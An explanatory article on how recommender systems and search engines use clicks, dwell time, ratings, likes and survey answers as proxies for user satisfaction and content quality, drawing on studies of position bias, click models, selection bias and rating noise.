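# Clicks, ratings and other engagement signals as measures of user satisfaction and content quality

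## Why recommender systems rank by clicks and other signals

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as posts, videos, news articles or products, from a large stock and orders them for a particular person. Facebook's Feed, the YouTube homepage and Amazon's product suggestions all come from such systems, and search engines do a similar job with web pages. The companies that run them would like to rank items by how well each will serve the person looking at it, but they cannot observe that. Their server logs record that a reader clicked on an article, spent forty seconds on the page, liked it or sent the link to a friend, but not whether the reader was glad to have opened it or whether it was any good. Companies therefore rank items largely by predictions of readers' actions.

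A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of a target they cannot measure directly. Here the targets are user satisfaction and content quality. The most familiar proxy is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it. An article with 30 clicks from 1,000 showings has a CTR of 3%. Engagement is a broader term for any recorded action on an item, including likes, replies, shares and time spent viewing. Engagement-based ranking orders items mainly by how much engagement a model predicts each will get from a given user. The usual alternative is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

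### From candidate posts to a sorted list

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) uses company posts, employees' papers and leaks to describe a sequence common to the large platforms, most of which keep their code private. Automated filters first remove items that break the rules. A step called candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that the user might want. It either collects recent posts from accounts the user follows or runs a small version of the main model that needs less computing power. The main model then scores and sorts the candidates. A last step adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen. The numbers differ between platforms. According to JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code that X (formerly Twitter) published in August 2026 narrows a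 few thousand candidates to 50 posts, of which 35 reach the user.

At the scoring step, models trained on past engagement estimate the probability that a user will take each of several actions if shown a given post. These models can be very large, but according to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), the best predictors are often how frequently this user has engaged with similar items and how frequently other users have engaged with this one. X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions in the May 2026 description of its feed, from likes, replies and video views to blocks and reports. Meta says Facebook's Feed uses over 100 prediction models.

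The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

Actions that signal dislike, such as blocking an author, carry negative weights and pull the score down.

The following example uses real weights and invented probabilities. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights in X's August 2026 code as about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Suppose two posts, a friend's holiday photograph (Post A) and a complaint about parking charges (Post B), compete for the top of one user's feed.

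| Action | Weight | Probability for Post A | Probability for Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| **Score** | | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 = **0.14** | 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.02 = **0.19** |

The complaint ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the reply weight were 1 instead of 5, the photograph (Post A) would score 0.10 and the complaint (Post B) 0.07, so the photograph would rank first. The order flips at a reply weight of 2.5. The user and the posts are the same in both cases, so the ranking here depends on how heavily the company chooses to weight replies.

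These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, and the formula does not count links that people have already copied. Hutchinson's article describes a copied link as worth 40 times a like, which is correct only as a ratio of the two weights. JOPR adds that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. In the table, the copied link has 40 times the weight of the like but still contributes less to Post A's total. A large weight may reflect how rarely people take an action more than how much the company values it.

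The weights also change. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, relayed an interpretation of the 2023 code in which one reply counted as much as 27 retweets. By August 2026 the ratio was five to one. Mick, a user who keeps notes on each code release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reported that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December.

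Some companies let an algorithm search for the weights that best serve a single overriding measure, and some revise their weights when the app's design changes. Thorburn and colleagues point out that if the like button gets bigger, more people press it and a press means less. Companies usually most want the weights to improve retention, which is whether users keep coming back, measured for example by daily active users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise retention in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, their account of a day-long workshop with staff from seven platforms. Experiments have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are more plentiful, but they mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

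Ranking formulas also never use engagement alone. The same paper describes hundreds of additional terms, including quality scores. An item's quality score is the same for every viewer and comes from human raters or from a classifier trained on their labels. Facebook's Feed also uses predicted answers to a survey question about whether a post was "worth your time".

### Three different targets

"Satisfaction" can mean what a person feels while looking at an item, or what they think of it later, once they know how it turned out. Content quality is a property of the item that doesn't depend on who is looking at it, such as whether a news report is accurate or a headline matches its article. Writing about recommender systems often doesn't distinguish these three things, and a good proxy for one may be a poor proxy for another.

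A quick reaction is a fair guide to the value of a joke or a picture, because people get nearly all of that value in the moment. Cunningham contrasts this with factual claims, whose worth readers cannot judge at a glance, and compares ranking them by engagement to selling apples by looks alone, which would fill the shops with handsome, bland apples. An accurate guide to pension rules may bore a woman of sixty while she reads it but earn her gratitude a year later. It may never be useful to her grandson, though its quality is the same for both of them. Later judgements can also mislead, since someone who enjoyed a false rumour and never learned that it was false has no reason to regret it. That is one reason why Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, recommend asking for judgements that are informed as well as retrospective. They cite research in which many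 people reported watching more television than they approved of afterwards.

Cunningham's claim that engagement necessarily measures the immediate reaction fits clicks and likes well, but not all engagement. A person who bookmarks a recipe or follows its author is planning to come back, and participants in the 2024 workshop regarded such high-intent actions as better predictors of retention than lighter ones.

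Economists distinguish between revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. If a reader opens celebrity stories every morning but tells a survey that she would like fewer of them, it isn't obvious which preference is the true one. She may be clicking on impulse, and her survey answer may describe the reader she would like to be. Stated preferences don't measure quality either. Cunningham writes that platforms that asked users directly were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes towards material the companies considered sensitive, in which he includes nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics.

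Social scientists judge any such measure by its construct validity, the degree to which it captures the intended concept. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) applies this idea to recommender systems and reports a trial on millions of Twitter users. It recommends that designers state what they value before choosing signals to represent it, then check and revise the result. A team that skips the first step can see click-through rate rise without knowing what has improved.

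Measuring recommendations by click-through rate (CTR) assumes that more clicks mean they are more relevant. Jannach and Jugovac (2019) review field tests in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* and observe that CTR cannot show whether people liked the article they opened. In one test, on Google News, a new method raised clicks on the recommendations by around 30% among relatively active users. These extra clicks replaced clicks on other parts of the page, so total clicks on the site did not increase.

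### Why clicks won

Clicks and views are easy to collect because servers log them anyway, and nearly every visit produces some. Direct feedback from users is scarce. A platform shows survey questions to a small fraction of its users, and on most platforms only a few per cent of people ever use controls such as "see less like this", according to Cunningham and colleagues. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

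A click is also recorded within seconds and tied to one person and one item, which is the form of data that a prediction model needs. Retention takes weeks or months to measure and is tied only to the person. If someone is still using an app in the spring, no record shows which of the thousands of posts she saw over the winter kept her there. Cunningham notes that the effect of a single item on retention can only be inferred from experiments.

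Ranking by engagement can also help people choose where to direct their limited attention, as bestseller lists and music charts have long done by showing what others chose. In the experiments that Cunningham reviews, people with engagement-ranked feeds used the service on more days than people with chronological feeds, typically by a single-digit percentage, and the gap in time spent was larger. The ranked feeds in such experiments also contain quality terms and other adjustments, so engagement can't account for the whole difference. Many engineers also argue that users' actions reveal what they want, and that a company is being paternalistic when it overrules those actions in the name of quality. Cunningham gives practical reasons too. Predicting clicks is a well-defined problem with a record of success, while judging quality is open-ended and exposes a company to charges of political bias.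 He writes that in 2020, engineers on Facebook's News Feed had instructions to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority".

Ranking by clicks and other signals is older than social media. Advertisers on the early web paid by the click, which required counting clicks, and search engines logged which results people chose. An early personalised version of Google News drew 38% more clicks on average than a list of the most popular stories, though the list did better on some days with big celebrity news. Film recommendation started from stated preferences instead. Netflix ran a public competition to predict its customers' ratings more accurately, but according to Jannach and Jugovac, it never used the winning method because nobody could show that the added accuracy would justify the engineering work. By then it was also clear that systems that maximised clicks rewarded headlines that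 promised more than the article delivered. This was an early case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. YouTube moved from clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time in 2012. Instagram and Twitter adopted ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021.

### Four senses of "maximise"

People often dispute whether a platform "maximises engagement", and the two sides are often talking about different decisions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a metric, two of which depend on experiments. An A/B test compares two versions of a product by assigning users to them at random. A holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps on an older version for months or years to measure long-run effects.

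| Level | What the metric decides | Usual period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What the whole company, or a team, aims for | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal | Whether a team's changes helped, compared with a holdout | 6 to 12 months | Change in daily active users, items viewed, quality |
| Launch decision | Whether to release a new feature after an A/B test | 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, items viewed, quality |
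| Ranking weight | Which item goes above which | Each time a feed loads | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

The parking complaint can illustrate all four. An engineer proposes raising the reply weight from 2 to 5, which lifts Post B above Post A. In a two-week A/B test, replies go up and other metrics barely change, so the company releases the change. Ten months later, users in the holdout group, who still have the old weight, are opening the app slightly more often than everyone else. The company's total of daily active users has still grown, because it has signed up customers in new countries. Someone who reads the ranking code will conclude that the company maximises replies, while its chief executive can truthfully say that its goal is daily active users.

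An article in Lawfare, some of whose authors work on Instagram's policies, argues that recommender systems don't focus solely on engagement, because they also use recency, information about the post and survey answers. Its authors have an interest in the matter, but the published formulas and the workshop paper support them on this narrow point. Critics are also right that predicted engagement makes up the core of most ranking formulas. Cunningham, who makes both points, adds that leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for retention, and that teams receive short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure. A company's leaders can therefore aim for retention while rewarding staff for engagement.

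The typical metrics at the four levels do not include user satisfaction. Retention comes closest, but it is also a proxy. A father may open an app every day because his daughter's school posts notices there, and he counts as a daily active user whether or not he likes anything else he sees.

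## What a click records

The system shows an item, the user notices it, the headline or picture attracts her, and she clicks. She finds out whether the item was worth opening only after she clicks. A server log records only that the item was shown and clicked. Click-through rate (CTR) therefore mixes several factors, including whether users notice an item and whether it attracts them. Researchers have spent about twenty years trying to separate these factors, mostly with data from search engines.

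### Position on the page

The simplest model of a click multiplies two probabilities:

P(click) = P(noticed at this position) × P(attractive)

Under the examination formula, a user clicks on an item if she notices it and finds it attractive. The chance that she notices it depends only on its position, and the chance that it attracts her depends only on the item and what she is looking for. Suppose a quarter of the people who notice a search result find it attractive. Its click-through rate is 20% in a position that 80% of users notice, but 10% further down the page, where 40% notice it.

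People may have seen an item with few clicks and passed over it, or they may never have seen it. Confusing the two can lead a company to choose the wrong system. Hofmann, Schuth and colleagues, in *Effects of Position Bias on Click-Based Recommender Evaluation*, trained five recommenders on a million film ratings and simulated users clicking on their suggestions. When the chance of noticing a film fell gently down the list, click-through rate put the recommenders in the same order as the ratings did. When that chance halved with each step down, the recommenders in second and third place swapped. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't establish how steeply the chance falls on a real page.

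Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. In the first round, which produced usable recordings from 29 students, they looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result may have been better, and the students may also have trusted Google to put the best result first.

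A second round, with usable recordings from 16 students, was designed to separate these explanations. Some students saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and some saw the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected any tampering. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their descriptions looked. The researchers then counted the searches in which a student clicked just one of the top two results:

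| Order of results | Judges preferred the first result | Judges preferred the second result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Students chose it 19 times out of 20 | Students chose it 2 times out of 7 |
| Top two swapped | Students chose it 15 times out of 16 | Students chose it 7 times out of 17 |

Students favoured whichever result was shown first, even when Google had originally ranked it second. If position had no influence, they would have picked the better result about as often in either place. The counts are small and the participants were all students, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

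The students also responded to the quality of the results. When the page was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so many people looked further down for something better. But they also accepted worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the clicked results had an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' ordering, where 1 is best, compared with 2.67 for the other two groups. Whether people click a result depends partly on the alternatives, so a mediocre article can get many clicks on a page of bad ones.

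The preference for the top result is also a problem for the examination formula. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, so differences in noticing can't explain it. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (Kang, 2026) reports a similar problem with carousels, the sideways-scrolling rows of films on services such as Netflix. Eye-tracking of 87 people over 3,477 interactions showed that the chance of someone clicking a film they had noticed still varied with the row it was in. The rows were in random order, so better films near the top can't easily explain the difference.

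### What the user saw first

Position also matters because people often stop once they have found something. In the cascade model, a user reads from the top, clicks the first attractive result and leaves. The probability of a click on a result is then its own attractiveness multiplied by the chance that nothing above it was attractive:

P(click on result 3) = P(3 attractive) × [1 − P(1 attractive)] × [1 − P(2 attractive)]

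If three results attract 50%, 40% and 40% of the people who look at them, their CTRs will be 50%, 20% and 12%. The second and third are equally attractive, but fewer people get as far as the third.

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the order of results on a major search engine to see how clicks changed. The cascade model explained the pattern near the top of the page better than a simple decline in attention did. The model's main weakness is that it allows only one click per search, while users often try several results.

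Whether users click a result depends partly on the results around it. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) illustrates this with an example from search logs. When British users searched for "myspace" and the site's international address came first, 97% of them clicked it. When the British address came first and the international one second, only 11% clicked the international one. Across all searches, moving from first to second place roughly halved a result's click-through rate, so a model that considered only position predicted that the international address would get 21% at the top. Chapelle and Zhang's model, which takes account of the results above, predicted 95%.

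*From Ranked Lists to Carousels* (Rahdari, Kveton and Brusilovsky, 2022) extended the cascade model to rows of items. In the extended model, a user goes down the page until a row's topic appeals to her, then reads along that row. In Kang's eye-tracking data, people usually looked at the films first and often never read the row's title, which doesn't fit the model well and suggests that a click model built for one layout may fail on another.

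### Correcting for position

If engineers know how often users notice each position, they can divide each click by that rate. A click in a position that 40% of users notice then counts as 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 clicks, to make up for the people who never saw the item. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this method, which is used because position can affect clicks more than relevance does. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) applied the same kind of weighting on a working search engine, and the results improved substantially.

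It is hard to measure how often users notice each position. The average CTR at each position is a poor guide, because search engines put their best results at the top, and those results would get more clicks in any position. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for short-term jobs, the probability that a user saved a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between the first and sixteenth positions. The platform had not randomised the order, so some of the fall may reflect weaker recommendations further down. A better estimate requires the same item to appear in different positions, which happens when a company deliberately shuffles results or compares two ranking methods in an A/B test.

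Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tested several corrections on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The full collection covers more than 1.2 billion searches, with expert judgements of the results for about 7,000 queries. The corrections reliably improved predictions of what people would click, but they did not consistently improve the ranking as the experts judged it, even though position clearly affected clicks on Baidu. Technical choices unrelated to position, such as which features of a page the model received, made a larger difference. The study tested only corrections based on the examination formula, so other methods might do better, but its findings are a reason not to treat better click prediction as evidence of better rankings.

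Another approach compares results with each other, which avoids having to estimate how often people notice each one. If someone clicks the third result but not the second, she has probably looked at both and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues found that such comparisons agreed with a judge's preference 80.8% of the time in the first round, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. That is a good result for a signal that is so easy to collect. When judges assessed the full pages instead of the descriptions, the figures were 78.2% and 86.4%. But, as Chapelle and Zhang point out, the comparisons always favour a lower result over a higher one. A system that learned from them alone would tend to reverse its existing ranking.

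### Attraction and satisfaction

Even a perfect correction for position would recover only how attractive an item looks. Take two invented articles:

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who click, among those who notice it | 30% | 15% |
| Share of people satisfied, among those who click | 30% | 90% |
| Clicks per 100 people who notice it | 30 | 15 |
| Satisfied users per 100 people who notice it | 9 | 13.5 |

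Now suppose everyone notices A, but only 40% of users notice B because of its position. B's CTR is then 6%, compared with 30% for A. Dividing B's CTR by 0.4 gives 15%, the CTR it would have if everyone noticed it. A still ranks first after this correction, even though B satisfies 50% more people than A.

Item A is clickbait, with a headline that promises more than the article delivers. Unlike the error from accidental clicks, the error from clickbait doesn't average out. A million more showings will give a more precise estimate of A's 30% click rate without bringing it closer to 9%. The error also grows if publishers learn to write for clicks.

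Chapelle and Zhang, who worked at Yahoo, tried to estimate satisfaction separately. In their model, a user reads down the results and clicks any that attract her. If a page satisfies her, she stops. If it doesn't, she continues to the next result with a fixed probability, which fitted the data best at 90%. The value of a result is then

value = P(attractive) × P(satisfied after clicking)

which gives 9% for item A and 13.5% for item B. The model infers satisfaction from what the user does next. If she comes back and clicks another result, the first page probably failed her. In a simplified version, the last click always counts as a success, so a person who tries three pages and gives up in annoyance enters the data as satisfied with the third.

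This inference added little. The researchers ranked results by estimated value and by attractiveness alone, then compared both rankings with professional editors' judgements. Including satisfaction improved the score by about 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. The improvement rose to 1.2%, which was significant, when the model also used clicks elsewhere on the page. A click on the link to the next page of results, for example, suggests that the last result the user opened was no good. The method would be harder to apply to a social feed, because people usually stop searching once they find what they want but often keep scrolling through a feed whether they are enjoying it or bored with it.

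Editors' judgements are also an imperfect standard. When the model and the editors both ranked one of two results above the other, they disagreed 20% of the time. For the query "adobe", editors favoured the company's home page, while most users clicked the link to its PDF reader, which was presumably what they wanted. For "travel insurance", users tended to choose well-known insurers, perhaps mistakenly, over small specialists whose pages were more relevant. A ranking system trained only on clicks scored 4% worse, by the editors' standard, than one trained on the editors' own judgements, and combining the two raised the score by 2%. Clicks were therefore useful evidence of relevance, especially in countries where the search company had few editors.

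### Missing clicks

People can also be satisfied without clicking. Someone who wants to know the height of a mountain may find it in the description under the first search result and close the page. Chapelle and Zhang acknowledge that their model omits this possibility. In the sample of Baidu searches that Hager and colleagues analysed, only 46.6% led to a click. The rest include searches where people read the answer on the results page, rephrased their question or gave up, and clicks alone don't distinguish between these cases.

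Clicks can fall because a service got worse or because it got better. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of Google's results, clicks per query dropped from 0.80 to 0.64 because the results near the top were worse. A search engine that started showing the answer above the results might see a similar drop because it had become more useful. Clicks are ambiguous in the same way on social feeds, where people can read some posts in full without opening them.

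Clicks may also move from one part of a site to another, as they did in the Google News test described earlier. A team that counted only the clicks on its own section would have reported a large success. Ignoring clicks elsewhere on the page can also make a good result look bad, for example when it appears next to a popular advertisement. Chapelle and Zhang found that search results often went without clicks because users had chosen an advertisement, a spelling suggestion or a shortcut on the same page. Including those clicks in the model improved its ranking by 2.2%.

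### Dwell time as a filter

The most common remedy for misleading clicks is to look at what happens after them, such as how long someone stays on the item (dwell time). A company can ignore clicks followed by a quick exit, or it can include expected viewing time in its ranking, as YouTube did when it stopped relying on clicks alone. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, note that video and content platforms have long used a version of click-through rate that counts only clicks followed by sustained viewing.

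Early studies reached different conclusions about whether reading time is a good sign of relevance. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reviews them. Two found that people spent longer on news stories that interested them, and another found that reading time and scrolling predicted relevance in general web browsing. For people searching for information, however, Kelly and Belkin found in 2004 that reading time did not indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and tasks. In 2005, Fox and colleagues reported that reading time worked well when combined with other signs, such as how a user left the page. The disagreement is understandable, because a longer stay often means more interest in a news story, but someone looking for a phone number wants to leave as soon as possible.

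The two invented articles show how many disappointed readers a filter must remove to change the ranking. Suppose 1,000 people notice each article. A gets 300 clicks and disappoints 210 people, while B gets 150 clicks and disappoints 15. A company then counts only visits of at least thirty seconds. All the satisfied readers stay that long, and so do a third of the disappointed ones, perhaps because they are still looking for what they expected from the headline. A now has 90 + 70 = 160 long visits, and B has 135 + 5 = 140. The filter has removed two-thirds of the disappointed readers, but A still ranks first. The filter would have to remove about 77% of them for B to overtake A.

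That calculation favors the filter because it assumes that satisfied readers never leave early. If B were a timetable where people found their train time in five seconds, the filter would discard most of the successful visits. Long visits are also ambiguous. A reader may spend ten minutes on a page because it is absorbing or because it is badly written, and a browser tab may stay open while the reader is away. Longer videos also tend to collect more viewing time because there is more to watch. Engineers can adjust for length by using the share of a video that someone watched, but people often finish a fifteen-second clip before they have decided whether they like it.

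### Clicks made in doubt

People also click because they are curious, because they want to rule something out, or by accident. Zou and colleagues studied what they call hesitation, when a person needs more time or information to decide whether an item interests her. They call it tolerance when she continues with the item for a while and then concludes that she didn't want it. Most recommender systems would record her click as a success.

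The researchers surveyed users of a Chinese website for software developers twice, receiving 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Of the respondents, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation, and 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they explored something at length and found it uninteresting. 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. Software developers are not typical users, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. Many of the questions also described the bad experience in a way that encouraged people to say yes, which probably raised the figures.

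Activity logs gave some support to the survey. On the shopping site Taobao, the researchers counted a click as tolerance if the user did not go on to save the item, add it to the basket or buy it. On the video app Kuaishou, they measured tolerance by the share of a video that a person watched, compared with her own average. Users who showed more tolerance one week were more likely to be less active the next. The Taobao result is hard to interpret because activity was also measured by counting clicks, and someone who clicks unusually often one week will probably click less the next, whatever she thought of the products. The label is also questionable, because a shopper who compares ten kettles and buys one has made nine clicks that count as tolerance, though all nine may have helped her choose.

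The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. Its ranking model had been learning from every click as a sign of interest. In the new versions, a click counted fully only if the person went on to watch more of the video than she usually would, which amounts to a dwell-time filter adjusted to each user's habits. The model treated the remaining clicks either as signs of disinterest or as weak signs of interest. The researchers ran four tests, each with 80,000 users in the experimental group and each lasting seven days. The table gives the average changes relative to users with the old version:

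| How the model treated clicks with short viewing | Test | Users returning the next day | Time spent on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| As disinterest | 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| As disinterest | 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| As weak interest | 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| As weak interest | 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Next-day retention rose on average in all four tests, and it was higher on 21 of the 28 days. The daily changes ranged from a fall of 1.82% to a rise of 2.70%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In three of the tests, people came back slightly more often while spending less time on the service. A company that judged the change by viewing time would have rejected it despite the gain in retention.

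Zou and colleagues suggest that people had not enjoyed most of the lost minutes. That is plausible, but no one in the experiment was asked whether they were satisfied, and a week is too short to know whether the extra visits would last.

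## What ratings, likes and survey answers record

Companies can also ask people what they think, through star ratings, like buttons and survey questions. The answers are still only proxies for satisfaction and quality, because a person has to decide to answer and then turn a feeling into a number, often on a screen that already shows how others answered. Each step adds errors, and collecting more answers removes only some of them.

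### Who rates what

People mostly rate things they chose, and they choose things they expect to like. Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 customers are horror fans who would give a certain film 4.5 stars, and the other 900 would give it 2. If 80 fans and 20 of the others watch and rate it, its average is 4.0. If everyone had watched and rated it, the average would be 2.25. The 4.0 accurately summarises what viewers thought, but it poorly predicts what the other customers would think. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because whether a rating exists depends on what it would have been.

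Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured this effect on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In 2006 they gave listeners thirty-second clips of ten songs picked at random from a pool of 1,000 and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. They compared these with the ratings that 5,400 of the listeners had already given to songs from the same pool during ordinary use. Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer among the random songs. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) describes the same contrast in Yahoo's music data. People who chose what to rate gave 1 star most often and 5 stars second most often. When the songs were random, each higher rating was rarer than the one below it.

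About 1,700 ratings in the LaunchCast study were for songs the same person had already rated. The old and new ratings agreed well, so the listeners had not become harsher. The difference in ratings came mostly from which songs they had rated in the first place.

Part of the cause is that listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked, so they seldom heard the rest. They also skipped many of the songs they did hear. The researchers asked how often they rated a song, depending on their opinion of it:

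| Opinion of the song | Share who said they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|
| Love | 94% |
| Like | 73% |
| Neutral | 37% |
| Don't like | 64% |
| Hate | 78% |

A song that most people find forgettable will therefore collect few ratings, and those will come disproportionately from people with strong opinions.

Selection also distorts the usual test of a recommender, in which engineers hide some of the existing ratings and measure how well the system predicts them. The hidden ratings also come from songs that people chose to rate, so a system can do well on this test and badly on unfamiliar songs, which are the ones it has to recommend. When Marlin and colleagues added a simple model of how opinions affect the decision to rate, predictions for the random songs improved significantly. Their random sample had limits too, since the listeners were volunteers and a short clip may not represent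 the whole song well.

### Noise and anchoring

The same person may also rate the same film differently on another day. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied this problem, called rating noise, in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. Members of MovieLens, a non-commercial site run by University of Minnesota researchers, rate films from half a star to five stars and receive recommendations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found 1,444 cases in which a member had rated a film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings were identical in 49% of cases. Their correlation was 0.86, where 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated.

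That is fairly good agreement for a scale with ten steps, though members who remembered their first rating may have repeated it. Some of the differences will be real changes of mind. The other differences barely affect a film's average over thousands of viewers, because the errors cancel out. They matter more for personalised recommendations, since a site usually has only one rating from each person for each film.

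Displayed scores cause errors that don't cancel out. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2003 and 2013 in which seeing a predicted rating moved people's own ratings towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose a viewer thinks a film deserves 3 stars, but the site predicts she will give it 4, so she gives it 3.5. The site's error now looks like half a star instead of a full one. Her 3.5 also helps train the next version of the system. A visible average or a count of earlier votes could have the same effect, which would give the first few voters influence over everyone after them.

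### Likes, stars and thumbs

A like is visible to other people, so it is partly a message to them. Someone may like a colleague's post about a promotion out of politeness, and avoid liking an article about debt that helped her a lot. Even a sincere like can be hard to interpret. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a like on a photograph of a celebrity at the Grammys could be for the ceremony, the artist or the dress.

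Netflix had a related problem with star ratings, which it replaced with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down in 2017. According to Variety, the company relied entirely on stars when it began personalising its service, and at one point held over 10 billion of them. In a statement published by Tubefilter (2017), Netflix said that many members had misunderstood what the stars were for. A member's rating served mainly to improve that member's own suggestions, whereas ratings on shopping and review sites contribute to a public average that helps other customers. Netflix expected people to see thumbs as a way to teach the system their tastes. In a 2016 test with hundreds of thousands of members, thumbs drew three times as many ratings as stars.

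Netflix had also found that star ratings predicted viewing poorly. Members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, its vice-president of product, told reporters that behaviour mattered more than ratings. Quartz's *Netflix doesn’t care whether you think the film is good* pointed out that the new buttons ask only whether the viewer liked the film. Some members had probably used stars to judge a film's quality and others to record how much they enjoyed it.

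A choice among five stars can carry at most about 2.3 bits of information, and a choice between two thumbs, the format that chatbots also use for feedback, at most one. Three times as many thumb ratings can therefore hold only slightly more information than the star ratings. The gain is larger if the extra ratings come from people who never used the stars. The viewing figures may also reflect a service that offers more silly films than documentaries, or a member who puts on a comedy while ironing but saves a documentary for an evening when she can concentrate. Her five stars for the documentary and three for the comedy could both be accurate.

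Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, tested the choice between ratings and behaviour on MovieLens. They assigned 1,508 volunteers at random to six recommenders, one trained to predict star ratings and another to predict positive actions. Positive actions were clicks for more detail, additions to a wish list and ratings of at least 4. Negative actions were ratings of 3.5 or below and clicks on "not interested". The table compares these two recommenders over each user's first month:

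| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of further pages of films per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction in a survey | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Training on actions roughly doubled the rate of positive actions and more than doubled the rate of negative ones. The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant, but with only about 60 answers per recommender, the survey could have missed a modest effect. Across the experiment, people who looked through more pages of films tended to be less satisfied, perhaps because they had trouble finding one.

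### Survey questions

An item-level survey asks a user about one item, for example whether a post was worth her time. The platform chooses which users and items to include, so it can draw a random sample. Clicks and likes come disproportionately from a small group of very active users, and a random sample avoids that bias if enough people answer.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording, because reasonable questions about the same post can measure different things. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found significant differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" also drew different answers.

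The workshop paper notes that companies can exploit this sensitivity by trying different wordings until they find an innocuous question that supports a controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey is not independent evidence for those measures.

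Several participants also said that it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A post doesn't have to be very good to be "worth your time", so the question does little to separate somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. YouTube dealt with this by using mostly positive options. In one of its surveys, they were "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

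Ratings on marketplaces can also cluster near the top because a low score may cost a driver or a host some income. If passengers give five stars to any driver who gets them home safely, a four-star rating amounts to a complaint, and a passenger who wants to be fair to an ordinary driver has to give five as well. Passengers can then use the average to spot the worst drivers, but not to tell good drivers from ordinary ones.

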